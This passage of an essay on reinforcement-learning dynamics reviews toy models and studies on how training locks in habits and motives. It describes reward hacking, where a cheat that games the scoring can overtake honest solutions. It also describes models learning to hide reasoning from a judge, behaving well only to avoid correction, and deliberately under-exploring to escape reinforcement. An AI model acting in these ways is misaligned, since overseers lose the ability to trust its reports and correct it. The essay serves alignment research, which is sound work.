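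| Unfair credit | Visits raise the success rate, but training still makes them rarer | Credit corrections, or linked attempts if the benefit comes in a later try | Corrections can favor useless actions, and linked attempts slow training |
| Lost randomness | The starting model took the action fairly often, and the trained one almost never does | A KL penalty, a higher clipping limit, or a bonus on actions instead of tokens | Bad actions stay in play too |

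If the agent lacks skill, a larger entropy bonus at the door mostly sends it into the room to fail more often.

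## Can the same dynamics fix unwanted habits or motives in a model?

The actions in the earlier examples earned different rewards, which gave a basis for favoring one of them. Often there is no such difference, because a reward function usually scores only the result of an attempt, and an agent can reach the same result in many ways. A coding agent might pass a test while writing calm or anxious reasoning, and it might treat the task as helping the user or as getting a high score. If two such habits or motives earn the same reward, the one the agent samples more often early in training can crowd out the other. "Motive" here means a pattern in the model's processing that shapes its choices across many situations, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

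### Two habits with the same reward

Geodesic, a research group in Cambridge, England, explored this possibility in 2026 with toy models. The agent makes a single choice among three actions, each with its own logit $\theta_i$. Under the exact policy gradient, a logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i-\bar R),$$

where $p_i$ is the action's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar R$ the policy's average reward. Each logit therefore moves by probability times advantage.

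Suppose actions 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, $r^*$, and action 3 earns less. Actions 1 and 2 have the same advantage, so whichever is likelier gets the larger push. The logarithm of their probability ratio is $\theta_1-\theta_2$, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1-p_2)(r^*-\bar R).$$

If action 1 starts out more likely than action 2, the first factor is positive. The second factor is also positive because the agent still sometimes takes action 3. The ratio of action 1's probability to action 2's therefore grows, which keeps the first factor positive, so the ratio keeps growing throughout training. Geodesic credits the first proof to Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

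Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the rarer action keeps some share in the end, but in this example it does not. Their proof shows that $e^{-\theta_2}-e^{-\theta_1}$ stays constant, which puts a ceiling on $\theta_2$, and that $\theta_3$ falls without limit. The three rates of change add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is constant. Since $\theta_2$ has a ceiling, $\theta_1$ must rise without limit to balance $\theta_3$.

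The agent in the table initially chooses among three actions with probabilities of 20, 10 and 70 percent. The first two actions earn a reward of 1, and the third earns 0.

| Chance of failing | Likelier habit | Rarer habit |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (start) | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 75% | 15% |
| 1% | 92.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 97.6% | 2.3% |

The rarer habit becomes more common at first, because probability shifts from failure to both habits. It later declines, but slowly, because the factor $r^*-\bar R$ shrinks as the agent fails less often. If training ended with the agent still failing 10 percent of the time, the rarer habit would be more common than at the start.

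This result depends on how the policy is built. Barzdukas and colleagues note that the natural policy gradient would keep the ratio at 2 to 1. The toy model also treats failure as an action that belongs to neither habit. If the agent instead chose a habit first and then succeeded equally often with either, both habits would have an advantage of zero, and the exact gradient would not change their shares. The more common habit could still increase its share through practice. If each habit needs its own skill, the agent gets better at the one it uses more, and that habit then earns more reward, as staying out did for the agent at the door.

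### Small groups and large steps

Two equally likely habits stay equally likely under the exact gradient, but sampling makes one more likely than the other. Geodesic ran simulations with RLOO in which every run started with the two best actions at the same probability. The runs ended with different mixtures of the two, and they differed more when the groups were smaller and the learning rate was higher.

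Chance can decide which habit takes over when the trainer uses small groups and large steps. Suppose there are two good actions, each with a 10 percent chance. About half of all groups of four would contain one of them but not the other, while a group of 64 would almost always contain both. If a group of four contains one success, by action 1, and three failures, a single update with the group mean as the baseline and a learning rate of 4 makes action 1 twice as likely as action 2. With a learning rate of 0.4, the update makes action 1 only 8 percent more likely than action 2.

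### A cheat that always works

Geodesic then made the rewards unequal, with an honest solution that works on 80 percent of tasks and a cheat that games the scoring and always earns full reward. While the agent still fails almost every time, the honest solution's logit rises faster than the cheat's if the agent is at least 1.25 times as likely to try the honest solution as to cheat. In the simulations, an agent that was equally likely to try either at the start learned to cheat, while one that seldom cheated at the start learned the honest solution first.

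As in the earlier convergence results, training with the exact gradient always converges to the highest reward, so the cheat eventually replaces the honest solution. Once the average reward is near 0.8, the honest solution has almost no advantage left, while the cheat has an advantage of about 0.2. The rarer the cheat has become, the longer the change takes. With a learning rate of 1 and no failures left, an agent that starts with a 1 percent chance of cheating would cheat half the time after about 270 updates. This would take about 2,500 updates from a 0.1 percent chance and 2.5 million from a chance of one in a million. A good start therefore delays the cheat, perhaps beyond the end of any real run.

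Sampling makes the delay less reliable. With small groups and large steps, some of Geodesic's agents sampled the cheat early and learned it, even though training on the exact gradient from the same starting points would have kept them honest for the same number of steps.

Geodesic warns that its toy models "definitely aren't proof" that language models behave this way. The toy models have three actions and one task, and their exact behavior depends on giving each action its own logit.

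### Motives that differ only outside training

In Geodesic's last model, the agent draws one of three motives, and the motive sets its chance of completing the task. One motive usually fails. The other two do equally well in training, but one of them mostly fails in new situations. Because these two earn the same reward in training, the earlier proof applies to them unchanged. Geodesic ran the model from several starting mixtures of the motives. The training curves were identical, but only the run that began with more of the good motive behaved well outside training.

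Barzdukas and colleagues built a similar mixture into real language models. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on transcripts of two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses the same questions when they are labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. The fine-tuned model spoke as each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, it almost always spoke as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A and fell from 40 percent to zero on B. A 27-billion-parameter model did the same, finishing at 92 percent on A and zero on B.

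In a variation, the model answered A questions after reasoning in English and B questions after reasoning in Chinese. Training on B raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40 to 95 percent, although the reward did not depend on language. Rewarding correct answers can therefore spread an unrewarded trait, which can do harm when that trait accompanies bad behavior. But these experiments do not test a tie in reward, because Bob's refusals earned nothing on A questions.

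Another of their experiments comes closer. The fine-tuning examples mixed three policies, which answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. These made up 80, 15 and 5 percent of the examples, respectively. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 rewards the last two policies equally. Afterward the model used the 2025 policy 81 percent of the time. If the ratio between those two policies had stayed at 3 to 1, that share could not have exceeded 75 percent, so the more common one seems to have gained a little. This evidence is weak because the paper describes the measurement in two ways, and one of them, counting only the model's most likely answer, exaggerates small leads.

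The rarer policy also remained in the mixture. When training moved to questions from 2026, which only that policy answered, its share rose to 96 percent. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout because no policy in the mixture answered them.

### The case for shaping which motives a model explores

The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) bases a proposal on the fact that reward doesn't distinguish between motives that lead to the same actions. It separates exploration of actions (what the model does) from exploration of motives (why it does it, and how it represents itself while doing it). Far more motives than actions are compatible with a high reward, so reward constrains motives less. If a developer bans a high-reward action, training keeps reinforcing it, and the model may learn to get around the ban, including through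 deception. Changing only the motive doesn't reduce the reward, so training should counteract the change less. The essay adds that companies already have commercial reasons to improve exploration of actions, but weaker reasons to care which motives come with them.

A trainer could use prompts that frame the task in a certain way, discard attempts whose reasoning shows an unwanted motive, or give the model a way to report a task that it could cheat on. The supporting evidence comes from related work. Models trained to write insecure code can start to behave badly in general, but this largely disappears when the training data presents the code as teaching material. Telling a model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable can also change how it behaves elsewhere, even if it exploits the scoring just as much. The essay calls this evidence suggestive because none of the experiments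 separates the effect of motives from that of actions.

The essay raises several objections to its own argument:

- **Stated motives may not be the real ones.** A model could learn to write well-meaning reasoning while something else determines its actions.
- **Motives may do no work.** They may be a human reading of patterns in behavior, in which case only the actions matter.
- **Long training may override them.** The character that a model acquires before reinforcement learning may not survive when reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining.

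One reader argued that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reward outcomes alone, because a judge could also score the reasoning. Another replied that this would teach the model to hide its reasoning from the judge. A similar concern applies to the essay's suggestion of discarding attempts with suspect reasoning, since this would keep any attempt whose reasoning merely looks good.

Geodesic mentions a reason why training might reduce bad motives anyway. A model that behaves well only to avoid correction will presumably slip now and then. It would then get slightly less reward than a model that behaves well sincerely, so training would favor a sincere motive even if it were rare. This works only if the slips happen during training and the reward function penalizes them.

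### Predicting which habits grow

The most extensive measurements come from a company that used this kind of model to plan its training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Let $f$ be the share of attempts that show some behavior. Let $g$ be how much more reward those attempts earn than the others, in units of the standard deviation within a group. The behavior's advantage is then $g(1-f)$, and that of the alternatives is $-gf$. Multiplying each by its probability and subtracting gives the change in the log-odds $L$ of the behavior:

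$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,f(1-f).$$

This is Geodesic's rule for two options. The constant $\kappa\eta$ represents the training method's speed. Reflection fitted $\kappa\eta$ on one completed run and reused it for the other runs. It measured $f$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups before reinforcement learning began.

A related equation predicts how much the reward itself will rise. Across 318 runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the starting model's pass@k. Squaring the correlations, the equation explains 62 percent of the variation in gains, and pass@k alone explains 21 percent. The correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right, because doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged.

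Those 318 runs test predictions of reward gains, not habits. For habits, Reflection reports that the equation predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions, but gives no overall error figure. The direction depends only on the sign of $g$, which is positive when the behavior gets more reward than the alternatives, and the starting share affects only the speed. Correct predictions of direction are therefore evidence that reward selects among habits, but provide little evidence about whether early frequency matters. By the same equation, a behavior with $g$ near zero stays at its starting share, so Reflection's model has no snowball effect for habits that don't affect reward.

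A habit's starting frequency alone appears to be a poor guide to how further training will change it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed quirks that the Tülu 3 models had picked up in supervised training through two later stages, the second of which was reinforcement learning. Some quirks grew and others shrank, but they generally did not disappear. The researchers found no simple way to predict these changes, though a measure like $g$ might have helped.

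A habit can also become common simply because it suits the training problems. In a controlled experiment from *Select and Improve* (2026), the share of attempts that used one style of reasoning rose to match the share of problems for which that style was best. Someone who looked only at the style's overall share might have concluded that training was amplifying a preference for it.

### Do dispositions from before reinforcement learning last?

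The same dynamics seem to lock in unwanted habits or motives in Gemini. A team at Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that most of the model's safety-related properties came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning contributed little. The team warns against assuming this of other models. *Primitives and Paths* describes earlier experiments in which changing the mixture of pretraining data changed which behaviors reinforcement learning later amplified.

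OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) points the other way. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, trained a second on documents about systems that behave badly, and left a third unchanged. All three then went through reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning. Afterward, the copies still scored differently on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same, and in agent tasks all three scored about the same. More reinforcement learning affected the scores more than the choice of documents did.

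This is evidence against the idea that every early disposition becomes fixed, but it doesn't closely test the toy models. Reinforcement learning can amplify only what appears in a model's own attempts, and training a model on stories about badly behaved systems may not make it behave badly in many of its attempts at a mathematics problem. A closer test would vary how often a trait appears in the attempts.

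### Keeping a model from cheating, or from improving

An agent that never tries a cheat can't learn it from its own rewards. Geodesic Research hopes to use this by building starting models that don't explore misaligned patterns, since patterns that reinforcement learning instills may be hard to remove. It says the field has not yet seriously tested how large the benefit is.

The protection weakens as the number of training attempts grows. If an agent cheats once in a million attempts, a run of 100,000 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of including a cheat. Beam's training used over 100 million attempts, which at that rate would include about 100 cheats. Learned avoidance helps mainly against cheats that take skill. Suppose a cheat requires finding the test files and altering them without breaking anything, and the honest solution earns a reward of 0.8 out of 1. Training then discourages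 the cheat unless attempts succeed more than 80 percent of the time. An easy cheat, such as printing the expected answer, works on the first try, so the only protection is that the agent rarely tries it.

The same narrowness can preserve a bad habit. In Reflection's equation, the speed of change depends on $f(1-f)$, which is as small for a habit that appears in 99.9 percent of attempts as for one that appears in 0.1 percent. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues write that below their threshold of successful groups, "the prior wins". Training is also slow to remove the last traces of a habit. If $g$ stays constant, reducing a habit from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes about ten times as long as reducing it from 10 percent to 1 percent.

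Avoidance can also hide a bad habit. If an agent learns to stay out of some state, training rarely corrects what it does there. If a user later puts the agent in that state directly, for example by handing it a half-finished task, it may act as it did before training. A capable model might also under-explore on purpose, so that training never reinforces behavior it is disposed to avoid.

Reflection used both kinds of correction on Beam. The model rarely declined questions it couldn't answer, so reinforcement learning had little of that behavior to reward. Reflection first fine-tuned the model on examples, two thirds of which declined to answer, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Of the test questions that the model declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41 percent wrongly at high effort before reinforcement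 learning and 12 percent afterward.

The other habit, asking needless questions in ordinary conversations, was too common. It came from training on tasks that required the agent to question a simulated user. Since the habit already appeared in many attempts, Reflection could reduce it by adding penalties to the reward, without new demonstrations.

General methods for widening exploration, such as an entropy bonus, also keep a model trying ways to game the scoring. If the reward function is fixed so that a cheat no longer earns reward, training won't reinforce the cheat even if the model finds it.
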